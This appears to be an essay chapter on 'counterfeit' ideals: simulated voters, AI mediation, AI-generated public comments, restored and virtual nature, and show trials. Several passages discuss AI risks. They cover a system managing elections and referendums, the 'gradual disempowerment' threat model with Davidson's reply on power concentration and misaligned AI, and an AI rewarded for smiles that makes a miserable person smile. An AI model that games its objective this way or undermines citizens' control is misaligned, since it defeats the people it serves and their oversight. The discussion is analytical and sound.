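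It would help to require a long public debate before any revision, to hold a vote in which opponents had time and money to campaign, and to bar the system from taking part. But these safeguards depend on free speech and clean elections, which are among the things the definition is supposed to secure. Citizens can revise the definition with some confidence that the result is their own while those protections work, but once they have failed, a system that has learned to manage two obedient parties can also manage a referendum on the meaning of democracy.

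A designer could respond by keeping part of the definition constant and leaving the rest open. The obvious part to keep constant is a version of Popper's condition, that citizens must be able to remove their rulers and reverse any revision they come to regret. Citizens could then argue freely about how much equality or deliberation to add. But this condition has to refer to what would happen if people tried to reverse a decision, and it would never be tested if the system kept them from wanting to try.

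## Simulated citizens and participation without influence

An AI system can also take over part of what citizens do without changing the definition of democracy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can predict a person's vote, draft a joint statement for people who disagree, or write to officials in a resident's name. These predictions, statements and letters look like public opinion even if the public had little say in them.

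### Simulated voters

In *silicon sampling*, a researcher describes a person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old woman with a college degree and moderate views, and asks it to answer a survey or vote as that person would. Thousands of these answers make up a synthetic electorate. According to *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), researchers use these electorates to supplement polls and to estimate what abstainers want.

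Qi and her co-authors tested the method on 10,912 responses to the American National Election Studies from people who reported their presidential vote in 2012, 2016 or 2020. They gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For 2020, each model's predictions matched about 85% of the reported votes. Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 percentage points and Llama's by 1.4.

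The errors within groups were much larger. For 2020, Claude put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men, 3.5 too high among women and 10.8 too low among people with at most a high-school education. Both models put it more than 13 points too high among Native Americans, though the sample included only 89 of them. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the overall estimate can look accurate despite large errors within groups.

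Stereotypes explain much of this. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, Claude chose the same candidate for that gender all 20 times. Leaving gender out of the full profiles cut its largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made it underestimate the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the error for Native Americans from 12.4 points to 25.8.

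An accuracy of 85% also means little on its own, since anyone who knows that an American calls himself very conservative can guess his vote. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every model with a simple demographic rule. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with 1,052 American adults. Simulations based on demographics matched 60.4% of people's answers to a general social survey, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Adding a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other questions raised the figure to 72.8%. That is fairly close to the practical limit, because people who retook the survey two weeks later repeated only 79.5% of their own answers.

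A simulated electorate can match every total in a real one and still combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Suppose half a town wants lower taxes, the other half wants a new hospital, and nobody wants both. A program that assigns each view by a separate coin toss gets both totals right, but about a quarter of its residents want both and another quarter want neither. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested for this fault by measuring how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated one. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample resembles real people as closely as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse. Six language models scored between about 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey. A program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, as in the town example, scored 1.16. All six models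 did worse than this crude method, although it had the advantage of using the real totals.

In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), simulated vote shares for the 2021 Czech election were about as accurate as late pre-election polls. But the models were released years after the election, so they may have learned the result in training. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that a sample of just 16 real people was significantly more reliable than the models.

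### Why a prediction is not a vote

Better models may remove these errors, so suppose a council has a perfect one and uses it instead of holding elections. If a resident had preferred the challenger, the model would have predicted a vote for the challenger. The result therefore depends on what she wants, whereas the man in Locke's locked room would stay there even if he wanted to leave. If democracy means giving people the government they would choose, the council has achieved it.

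But the resident has no power over the result. She can't withhold her vote, and if the council edits the output or switches the model off, she has no ballot to recount. Pettit would say she depends on the council's goodwill. A vote also authorises something, as a signature does. Even if a bank knows for certain that a customer would accept a loan, it can't treat her as having signed for it. The losers would also have little reason to accept a defeat that the winner's computer had predicted.

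The case for prediction is stronger for people who never vote. An election gives their wishes no weight, so even a rough estimate might be fairer. Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 residents vote, and they choose by 33 to 27 to close the library. Of the other 40, 30 would keep it and 10 would close it, so the whole town would keep it by 57 to 43. A model that predicts the wishes of 80% of the non-voters correctly makes eight mistakes. If it is equally accurate about both sides, it misjudges six supporters of the library and two opponents, and adding its predictions to the votes keeps the library open by 53 to 47. If all eight mistakes are about supporters, the library closes by 51 to 49. The model is 80% accurate in both cases, so the town can't judge from its accuracy whether to trust the result.

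Qi and colleagues found mistakes that lean in one direction. Their models misjudged several groups, including people with little education, who are also less likely to vote in the United States. Nobody knows how accurate the models are for non-voters, because Qi and colleagues left them out. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tests whether models can recommend a party to German voters. It analyzes only the 6,022 of 7,337 respondents who said they had voted in 2025, since the others had no vote to compare with the recommendation. Interviews like those of Park and colleagues would help, but a person who gives a two-hour interview can say directly what she wants. A council could reasonably use a model to find out whom it hasn't heard from, and then send someone to ask them.

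### Machines that mediate

Other systems start from what real people have said. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

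The study involved 5,734 participants. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the statements included dissenting views rather than appealing only to the majority. Participants' opinions also tended to converge, and the results held up in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the British population. The second model in effect simulates a set of citizens, but the real citizens see the draft and can correct it, which makes the system much safer than one that only predicts what people would say.

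Endorsement is still only an indicator of agreement. People who want to close a railway and people who want to keep it can all endorse the statement that the town needs reliable and affordable transport. A search for widely acceptable statements may favour vague ones like this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports two criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that whoever chooses the target, the training data and the rule for combining opinions also chooses what deliberation is for. Participants can criticise the draft from inside the process, but not these choices.

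*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers whether AI mediators could serve very large groups. The political scientist James Fishkin had argued that broad participation, serious discussion and equal contributions are hard to achieve together. A machine can handle far more opinions than a human mediator, but *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time but removes much of the reason to deliberate, since a person who stays away hears none of the arguments. Her representative may concede a point without her having changed her mind, so she may reject the agreement when she reads it.

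The greatest loss of influence can come after the discussion. Participants' preference for the machine's wording is not evidence that a government will act on the statement. A minister could invite 10,000 people to deliberate, publish a statement that most of them endorse, and carry on with his original plan. Because their opinions would have shaped the statement, they could easily overestimate their effect on the plan, like the participants in the Goldsmiths card trick.

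### Comments that nobody wrote

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles considered phasing out gas appliances. The proposed rules would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces, according to KFI AM 640's *Bill Handel* (2026). The board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, which it rejected by 7 votes to 5. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by GovTech, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign, and Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that he had ties to industry.

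When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it. Advocates asked prosecutors to investigate and said nobody knew who had paid for the campaign or how many identities it had used without consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026). State lawmakers later made a similar request, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

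The three denials don't show that most of the comments were false. Other residents may have approved a machine-drafted letter, which is much like signing a petition. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the board, but the 7 to 5 vote doesn't show why members voted as they did. Such a campaign would have needed little influence, though, since one changed vote would have produced a tie.

A campaign like this turns one client's position and a list of names into thousands of separate letters. Officials could once take a full mailbag as a sign that many people cared enough to write. Once they know a machine can fill it, they have reason to discount every letter, and a resident who spent her evening writing one loses influence because of a campaign she had no part in. Checking identities would expose invented or borrowed names, but it would not show how much the signatories care. An agency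 could avoid part of the problem by judging the arguments instead of counting the letters, because 20,000 versions of the same argument would then count as one.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens could lose their influence even if they went on voting in person and officials counted every ballot honestly. In outline, their argument about the state runs as follows:

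1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
2. As AI systems become better or cheaper at these jobs, competition pushes firms and states to replace people. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. A government that gets its revenue, administration and security from machines loses less by ignoring its citizens.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People without wages have less money to support parties or newspapers, for example, and media produced by machines influence what they ask for.

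No machine has to seize power for this to happen, and by the end it may be impossible to reverse.

In Przeworski's model, the same elections could continue while the winner left the losing party much less. In the earlier example, rebellion was worth 375 units to the losing party, so the winner had to leave it an average of 37.5 units a term to keep the peace. If an army of machines cuts the rebels' chance of winning from 50% to 5%, rebellion is worth only 37.5 units in total, and the winner has to leave the losing party an average of only 3.75 units a term.

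One objection is that politicians still need votes to stay in office. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says that people will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people will keep the vote and still doubt that it will protect them. Pensioners' votes count because soldiers, judges and clerks would refuse to help a government that ignored an election, and machines might replace these workers.

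Ministers may also lose touch with citizens without meaning to. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) discusses Robodebt, an automated system in Australia that demanded repayments from welfare recipients and left them to prove they didn't owe the money. Notices were hard to contest, which kept complaints from reaching the cabinet, so a disastrous policy could last longer than it would have under human clerks. Robodebt used a crude calculation rather than advanced AI. It is also evidence that citizens still had influence, because a court challenge helped to end it and a royal commission investigated it after voters changed the government.

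The strongest reply comes from Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that people would still own the machines and the income they produce, and could tax anything the machines earned for themselves. Those who formally control the state and the leading AI companies would keep their power as long as their systems were *aligned*, which roughly means doing what these people wanted. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing control, and the group would be small enough to agree on a response. He therefore thinks the argument must assume misaligned AI to show that everyone loses power. Without that assumption, it leads to power being concentrated among a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration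 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

This is a good reply to a claim about humanity as a whole, but Davidson concedes most of what matters for democracy: that states could lose their reason to put citizens' interests first, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. If a few dozen such people ran a country, it would be a counterfeit democracy even if it held regular elections and they controlled their machines perfectly.

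His assumption that formal power will remain real may also be wrong. The British government acts in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide what it does. An administration run by AI could come to treat ministers the same way, preparing every option and leaving them to sign. The comparison has a weakness, because English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so ministers might resist too.

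Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the collective resistance and open conflict that have often changed the course of earlier technologies. Davidson adds that a gradual decline would give people time to understand the danger and respond. Both are probably right that people would resist if they noticed early. But they might not notice, because turnout could look normal and votes could be counted honestly throughout. Resistance also works best while people can still withhold something the government needs. A strike by tax clerks can force a government to negotiate today, but it would achieve little once machines could collect the taxes without them.

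## Simulated and restored nature

Most people judge a forest by how it looks and how it makes them feel, and other things can produce the same look and feeling. A mining company can plant new trees where it felled old ones, a county can put up plastic trees, and a screen can show a wood to someone in a room without windows. So it may be possible to wirehead nature, even if that seems harder than with freedom or democracy because a forest would exist whether or not anyone valued it. Whether these substitutes are counterfeits depends on what people value in nature.

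### The restoration thesis

In *Faking Nature*, the Australian philosopher Robert Elliot (1982) imagines a company that wants to mine beach sand for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone agrees that the dunes are valuable in themselves. The company offers to rebuild them afterwards and says that any loss will be temporary. Elliot calls this the *restoration thesis*, the claim that creating something equally valuable later makes up for the destruction.

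Australian politicians were using the argument at the time. Doug Anthony, the deputy prime minister, suggested that sand mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about how the companies repaired the land. An official inquiry had concluded that even successful replanting would not save the "overall impression of a wild, uncultivated island refuge". But a skilled restorer might preserve such an impression, so Elliot looked for a loss that would remain even if nobody could tell the land had been mined.

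Elliot argues that two landscapes alike in every detail can differ in value because their origins differ. An engineer who disagreed would be assuming that only a thing's present features count. Suppose somebody promises Elliot a Vermeer for his birthday and gives him an exact replica of one that no longer exists. His pleasure ends when he finds out, although the painting looks the same. If a thief swapped a real Vermeer on his wall for a perfect replica, he would lose something of value without knowing it. He also imagines treasuring a carving until he learns that somebody committed murder to get the bone for it. He thinks origin also affects the value of a forest, which people value partly because it grew without human design and is continuous with the past.

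Elliot points out that the comparison with painting has a limit, because people judge a painting partly by what the artist intended, and nobody intended a forest. His examples therefore show that it is reasonable to care about origins, but they don't show how much origins matter in nature. He concludes only that a perfect restoration would still leave some loss, which other considerations might outweigh. He doesn't think everything natural is good, since disease is natural, and he accepts that people may improve a barren landscape by making it richer.

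Critics may reply that no wilderness is natural any more, because it survives only where governments protect it. Elliot answers that a park boundary keeps damage out and leaves the land inside continuous with its past, whereas restoration starts after that continuity has been broken. This answer works for a park that is only fenced off, but less well for one whose rangers cull deer and light controlled fires every year.

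### John's three wildernesses

Elliot then imagines a man called John, who loves wilderness, being deceived in three ways. In the first, a captor attaches him to an experience machine like Nozick's, and he seems to go on a long hike. In the second, kidnappers remove his blindfold in a plastic wilderness with synthetic leaves and an artificial breeze. In the third, he walks through a real forest without knowing that restorers planted it after miners had stripped away one that was thousands of years old.

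| Where John is | What he still has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | The thrill, and the belief that he is hiking | The hike, and any landscape at all |
| Plastic wilderness | A real walk among objects that he really sees | Living things |
| Restored forest | Living trees and animals of the original species | An unbroken natural history |

Elliot thinks John gets less than he wants in every case, though Elliot finds incomparably more value in the restored forest than in the plastic one. He also has some sympathy for the complaint that a forest that grew back by itself falls short, because the mine still interrupted its history.

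If John learned the truth, he would dismiss the machine and the plastic as shams. People would disagree about the restored forest. Someone who wants living trees and native animals gets them, regardless of the forest's history. But John wants a forest that people did not make, so for him the restored one is a counterfeit.

All three stories involve a trick, and readers may be objecting to that. Someone who read about the mine on a sign at the entrance and then enjoyed the walk would not obviously be missing much. Elliot gives a better example from his own life, in which nobody deceived him. He had long admired a stand of tall, evenly spaced mountain ash, but he valued it less once he discovered that people had planted it after a fire destroyed the original forest. He adds that someone with more expertise would have noticed the signs of planting at once, and that a faked forest is worth less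 partly because an expert may always detect it. This last argument is weaker than the others because it only gives a reason to doubt that anyone can make a perfect copy, whereas the appeal to origins is the only one that explains what would be wrong with a perfect copy.

### Plastic trees

In the early 1970s, a roadside strip in Los Angeles County had only 11 to 18 inches of soil above a new culvert, too little for real trees. County officials put up artificial ones, with factory-made leaves and branches wired to plumbing pipes set in epoxy-coated rock. Vandals tore some down, and the county stopped adding more.

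In *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (*Science*, 1973), the planning scholar Martin Krieger guessed that very little was wrong with them. His central claim, which the philosopher Mark Sagoff quotes in *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, was that "the demand for rare environments is a learned one". Krieger thought that if advertising had taught people to want wilderness, public policy could teach them to want places likely to be available cheaply. By that reasoning, plastic trees could replace even the redwoods.

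On a strip that can't support a tree, plastic trees don't displace living ones, and drivers who know they are plastic have no false beliefs about them. Krieger is probably also right that people learn to love wilderness. But people also learn to value fair trials, and that doesn't mean schools should teach them to prefer cheaper trials in which the judge has already decided. His policy would deliberately produce adaptive preferences. It also matters what people learn. Elliot, drawing on the philosophers Val Routley and Holmes Rolston, says that people who understand how a forest works see and value more in it. This learning depends on facts about the forest, whereas an advertising campaign for plastic trees could succeed whatever the facts were.

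### Forgery or repair

In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Andrew Light thinks that Elliot chose the wrong comparison, because someone who repairs a damaged painting isn't a forger. He separates *malicious* restorations, which people use to justify harming nature, from *benevolent* ones, which repair earlier harm and aren't used to justify more. The charge of forgery fits the sand-mining company but not volunteers who replant a hillside that somebody else stripped.

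Light imagines a great painting in three panels. A road accident damages the middle one, and a skilled restorer repairs it. People value the painting as a whole, and the repaired panel still connects the other two. A restored wood might similarly connect two protected wildernesses as the corridor animals use to travel between them. Light argues that such a wood has natural value of its own as part of the larger ecosystem. If all restored nature were merely fake, it would be hard to say why anyone should keep this wood rather than tear it out and plant another.

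Light then raises a difficulty for his own view. After a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer in 1972, the Vatican reattached the broken pieces it could use and made the rest from a plaster cast. In a 1978 article, Sagoff called adding new material *integral* restoration, as opposed to *purist* restoration, which only cleans a work and reattaches original fragments. Light agrees with Sagoff that the repaired statue is partly the curator's work. He concedes that most ecological restoration is integral too, and can't recover the full value of the original. Some of it is closer to purist, such as clearing introduced plants so that native ones return, or stimulating microorganisms already in the soil to clean it.

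In *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, a longer version of the argument, Light (2009) notes that Elliot's 1997 book took a more nuanced view of restoration. The philosopher Eric Katz remained harsher. In *The Big Lie* (1992), he treated restored land as an artefact and restoration as a way of dominating nature. Light also imagines a mad curator who hires someone to knock off the Madonna's nose so that the statue will fit through a door, knowing that he can replace the nose from a cast. Light thinks the curator's scheme makes both the act and the repaired statue worse.

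This seems to confuse judging the person with judging the result. The curator deserves to lose his job, but the new nose is no worse than an honest restorer's. If a mining company and a charity planted the same seeds on equally ruined soil, the two forests would shelter the same birds. Motive matters more when a government decides whether to allow the mine. Even then it is a poor guide, because a company can cite the charity's success as evidence that it can repair any damage. Officials would do better to ask whether the damage would have happened without the promise of repair.

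### Three meanings of ecological balance

Bostrom thought a programmer would struggle to define ideals such as ecological balance. The phrase could mean a working system, a list of species or an unbroken history. Suppose that an old wood above a town holds the soil in place, cleans the water and shelters 300 species, and that nobody has ever cleared it.

If balance means a working system, a company can fell the wood, plant fast-growing foreign trees that hold the soil equally well, and dig reed beds to clean the water. If it means a list of species, the company can move all 300 into a botanical garden and enclosures, where keepers feed the animals and none of them hunt. If it means an unbroken history, the town can leave the wood alone while deer eat every seedling, and the wood will still meet the definition until the last old tree falls. Each of these outcomes literally satisfies one definition,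 but few people who cared about the wood would accept it.

An unbroken history is also easy to counterfeit, because nobody can observe it directly. A buyer can test the water or count the birds again, but may have only old maps and the seller's word as evidence that a wood is ancient. Tree rings and pollen in the soil can expose some false claims.

A conservation law could require land to be natural in all three senses. It would exclude the plantation, the enclosures and the dying wood, but also most of the countryside in long-settled regions, including restored land worth protecting. Scoring land on each sense and adding the scores would avoid this, but a developer could then offset a lost history with extra species, just as a country can offset fraudulent elections with a free press in an index that averages its components.

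### A window, a screen and a wall

People who promote virtual nature usually make a more modest claim than the mining company does. They say that an image of a forest gives people some of the benefits of a real one, a claim psychologists can test. *A Plasma Display Window?* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) compared three versions of a university office, with 30 people in each. One had a glass window overlooking a natural scene, another had a plasma screen showing essentially the same view live in high definition, and the third had a blank wall.

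According to a summary by the Center for Health Design (2015), the participants were students aged 18 to 34. They waited for five minutes, did four tasks such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, and waited again. Before each activity, a researcher gave them instructions, which caused mild stress and raised their heart rate. Kahn and colleagues measured how quickly their heart rate fell during the first minute of the activity. It fell faster with the window than with the wall, but no faster with the screen than with the wall. Students were as likely to look at the screen as at the window, but they looked at the window for longer. Those who spent more time looking through the window tended to recover faster, while time spent looking at the screen made no significant difference.

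Participants were not assigned fully at random. Because the screen was hard to install and remove, everyone who had it took part in the first five weeks and everyone who had the window took part in the next five, with half of the wall group in each period. The people who got the window may therefore have differed from those who got the screen. Only the window let in daylight, which can be good for people, although the Center for Health Design notes that variation in the amount of light had no significant effect on recovery. The screen was also flat and lacked *parallax*, the way near objects seem to shift against distant ones when a viewer moves. With groups of 30, the experiment could also have failed to detect a small benefit from the screen.

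### Studies of virtual nature

Later experiments used better screens and virtual reality headsets. *An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) combined six that compared a real place with a simulation of the same place or a very similar one. The real place improved positive feelings much more than the simulation did, by 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Negative feelings generally fell in both settings, with no clear difference between them. The experiments were small, with 24 to 82 participants each, mostly young adults. In one, 19 of 26 people reported *cybersickness*, which resembles motion sickness and would probably worsen mood whatever the headset showed.

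Fan and Baharum (2024), in *The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction*, reviewed ten articles on recovery from stress, with 886 participants in total. They found practically no difference between digital and actual nature (−0.01 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.12), and more immersive technology didn't change the result. But both a wood and a video of it give people several quiet minutes, so if the rest is what helps, the two will score alike. To find out whether the image adds anything, researchers need another group with nothing to look at, like the one that faced the wall in Kahn's office.

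Newer studies still give mixed results. In *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood*, a randomised trial with 120 older adults, both virtual and actual nature raised positive feelings more than an urban setting did. Heart rate and blood pressure did not differ significantly between the groups. *A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects* covers university students and includes only two studies that compared virtual reality with real nature. In one, virtual and real walks improved thinking about equally, and in the other, only the real outdoors improved positive feelings. Poudel, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Digital Nature Interventions on Positive Psychological Outcomes*, reviewed 67 publications and called digital nature promising for people with little access to the outdoors. They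 found no studies from poor regions, where headsets are also hardest to get.

People can also be wrong about whether a virtual landscape soothed them. *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress* describes an experiment in which participants said afterwards that viewing virtual nature had helped them prepare for a stressful task and recover from it. Neither their physical responses nor their ratings at the time showed a significant benefit, although the researchers couldn't rule out a small one. A study that relied only on what participants remembered would have concluded that the treatment worked.

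Self-reports also dominate the research on pain. University of Vienna's *Nature exposure is associated with reduced self-reported pain* (2026) summarises 62 studies with 4,439 participants, in which exposure to nature, from simple pictures to virtual reality, was associated with small to moderate reductions in reported pain. The underlying paper, *Nature exposure reduces self reported pain* (2026), cautions that the results varied widely and many could be biased. According to Neuroscience News' *Does Nature Really Help Reduce Negative Emotions?*, a separate analysis of 33 studies found that even imagined nature reduces negative emotions, which, if correct, means that feeling better is not evidence that real nature is present.

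Experiments like these can show whether a substitute soothes people. For a patient in a windowless ward who wants relief, that may be all that matters, and a screen that provides it isn't a counterfeit. But the experiments can't show whether the substitute lacks anything of value. Elliot assumes that the substitute works, since the plastic wilderness thrills John until he learns what it is. A virtual forest that scored as well as a real one on every scale would therefore not refute him, and the plasma screen's failure doesn't support him, because a better screen might have worked.

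Light's distinction also applies to screens that show nature. A screen that comforts patients becomes an excuse if the hospital cites the research to justify selling its garden to a developer. Soga and Gaston (2025), who reviewed studies of natural views through windows, suggest planting trees and creating pocket parks near homes and workplaces. This would add real trees to the area and give people who can't easily go out a view of them.

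### Shifting baselines

Screens may also change what people expect of nature. The psychologist Peter Kahn, who led the plasma-window experiment, traces this worry to a study he published with a co-author in 1995. Kahn (2015) recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* that they interviewed 72 Black children in inner-city Houston, who said the environment mattered to them personally and morally. Two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, but far fewer thought that Houston, a heavily polluted city, had these problems.

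Kahn's explanation is *environmental generational amnesia*. Mongabay's *Replacing natural experiences with technology hurts humans and the natural world* (2009) describes this as people taking the environment they meet in early life as normal and measuring later damage against it, instead of against what was there historically. Biologists call this *shifting baselines*. If a river has 1,000 salmon and loses a fifth of them in each generation, the first generation sees the number fall to 800, the second sees it fall to 640, and after five generations about 330 are left. The total loss is 67%, but each generation has seen a loss of only 20%.

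These people differ from Elster's fox, who knew about the grapes and talked himself out of wanting them. A child who has only ever seen a few salmon doesn't know that any are missing. The effect is much like that of Krieger's policy, but nobody has to carry out a policy, because children learn to accept the poorer river by growing up beside it.

University of Washington's *Humans may be losers if technological nature replaces the real thing* (2009) reports on an article in which Kahn and two graduate students, Rachel Severson and Jolina Ruckert, extend the worry to technology. Ruckert told Mongabay that robot and virtual pets were beginning to replace children's contact with live animals, and that these substitutes could change what people regard as a full experience of nature. Someone who knows forests mainly from a headset may be quite satisfied with a virtual one, so an experiment that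 measured only her satisfaction would rate the headset more favourably because she had little experience of real forests.

Interviews alone can't establish that a baseline has shifted, because older people may remember the past as better than it was. Catch records, photographs and old surveys can check these memories, unless someone has falsified the evidence, as officials have sometimes falsified air pollution readings. A town can also close one stretch of its river to fishing so children can see what the river looks like with more fish.

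## Does every ideal have a counterfeit?

A river can lose most of its salmon while everyone who lives beside it stays content. Nobody can lose a pleasure that way, because to have a pleasure is to feel it. An ideal can be counterfeited only if the sign of it can appear without the ideal itself. How far the sign can separate from the ideal depends on what makes the ideal real, which may be a feeling, other people's acceptance, facts in the world or a history.

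### What makes an ideal real

For a hedonist, pleasure is its own indicator. If a woman on the wire seems to herself to feel pleasure, she does feel it, and she can be wrong only about its source. Other people can still be wrong about her, because they judge by her smile or her answers to a questionnaire, and an AI rewarded for smiles could make a miserable person smile. She may also misremember the experience afterwards. But while the feeling lasts, an ideal made wholly of experience can't be faked for the person having it. It can fail only by literal satisfaction, as in the case of the better wire.

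Money, marriages and political offices exist because people accept them. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle gave the rule as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a slip of paper from the central bank counts as money in its country's shops. The legal scholar John Danaher explains in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that such things depend on human minds, but no one person can change them. A man can't change his bank balance by imagining more money in his account.

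One person can therefore easily be wrong about a social fact, but it is harder for everyone to be wrong together. In 1925 the Bank of Portugal discovered that a swindler, Artur Alves dos Reis, had forged its authorisation and persuaded its English printers to make banknotes for him. Shops had accepted the notes, and the bank found them so hard to tell from its authorised ones that it exchanged both kinds. The swindler's notes lacked only the bank's authorisation, and a shopkeeper who handed one in on time lost nothing.

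Other ideals depend on facts that hold whatever people feel or accept. A wood can fail to hold the soil on a hillside, and a cell door can be locked, even if the whole country believes otherwise. These ideals are easy to counterfeit, but an inspector can often expose the fraud by testing again. The kind of history Elliot valued in forests is harder to check. Most ideals depend on more than one of these things, and counterfeiters need only supply the parts people look at.

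### The transformation machine and the result machine

The experience machine can make a coward feel brave without making him brave. Nozick therefore imagined a *transformation machine*, which turns its user into whatever sort of person he would like to be, as long as he remains himself. Suppose Vera learns the piano over fifteen years, and Walter gets the same skill from the machine in an afternoon. Walter can then play anything Vera can, and if he also asks for courage, he will stand his ground when it matters. Both changes are real, because skills and traits are facts about what someone can or would do.

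Self-development is different if it means becoming better through one's own efforts, because Walter didn't improve that way. If he tells people that he practised for years, he is passing off a counterfeit. But if he thinks self-development means having the qualities he admires, the machine satisfies his definition. How much he has missed seems to depend on the quality. People don't think less of a woman's eyesight because a surgeon corrected it, and a man who was born patient is as patient as one who struggled to become so. Effort matters more for qualities that people admire as achievements than for those they want because they are useful.

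The machine works from its user's idea of the person he would like to be. If it could change that idea too, it could leave a coward as he is and make him admire caution. He would then be the person he wants to be, just as Elster's fox has all the grapes he wants. Nozick's later essay contains a reply. He argued that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. If he is right, people who stop wanting contact with reality still lose something important when they lack it.

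Nozick thought that nobody would use the transformation machine to become the person he wished to be and then plug into the experience machine. He inferred that something besides experiences and character matters, perhaps making a difference in the world. So he imagined a *result machine*, which produces any result its user would have produced. Suppose a doctor called Rosa would reduce malaria in her district from 1,000 cases a year to 100, at a steady rate over 20 years, and the machine does it overnight instead.

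The patients' good health is real, not counterfeit. Whether Rosa has made a difference depends on what would have happened without her. If the machine would have done nothing until she switched it on, she caused the result, although with little effort. If it would have acted anyway, she is like the people in the card trick who thought their choices affected which card they got. But if she refuses the machine so she can do the work herself, the district will have about 9,000 more cases over the 20 years. Most people would want her to accept it, which suggests the wish to make a difference should carry little weight when other people's health depends on the result.

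Each machine produces real results, such as Walter's courage and the patients' recovery, so an inspector who checked only those results would find nothing wrong. If anything is missing, it is the person's own part in bringing them about. To include that part, a definition of the ideal has to specify who did what.

### Show trials and fair hearings

Justice also depends on how a result comes about. In Moscow in August 1936, sixteen defendants, including the old Bolsheviks Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, confessed in open court to plotting against Stalin. The trial had judges, a prosecutor and foreign reporters, and the court sentenced all sixteen to death. One defendant said he had met Trotsky's son at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen in 1932. A Danish newspaper soon reported that the hotel had been gone since 1917. The Moscow trials still convinced some experienced observers. Joseph Davies,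 the American ambassador and a trained lawyer, attended two later ones and told Washington he thought the prosecutors had proved their case.

A *show trial* is a trial whose organisers have settled the outcome in advance. The verdict alone can't identify one, because an honest court sometimes convicts an innocent person by mistake and a show trial may convict someone who happens to be guilty. The test, as with a sham election, is whether different evidence would have led the court to a different verdict. A judge who applies a cruel law impartially passes this test, and if justice means only the impartial application of law, his court literally satisfies the ideal.

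Defendants and litigants can't usually observe what a judge would have done in another case, so they judge fairness by how the court treats them. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people in simulated disputes thought a procedure fairer if they could control how their side presented its evidence. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, tested whether giving an opinion makes a procedure seem fairer even when it can't change the decision. An experimenter set 179 students a target for a task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, too late to change the target, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

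The students' belief that they had some control explained part of this effect but not all of it. They may also have taken being heard as a sign of respect, which a person can reasonably value even when it changes nothing. If so, their ratings accurately reflected how the experimenter treated them, but would mislead anyone who used them to measure influence. A court could exploit this by giving every tenant a long, courteous hearing and then ruling for the landlord. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun warned in 2005 that authorities could use procedures that feel fair to win acceptance of unfair outcomes.

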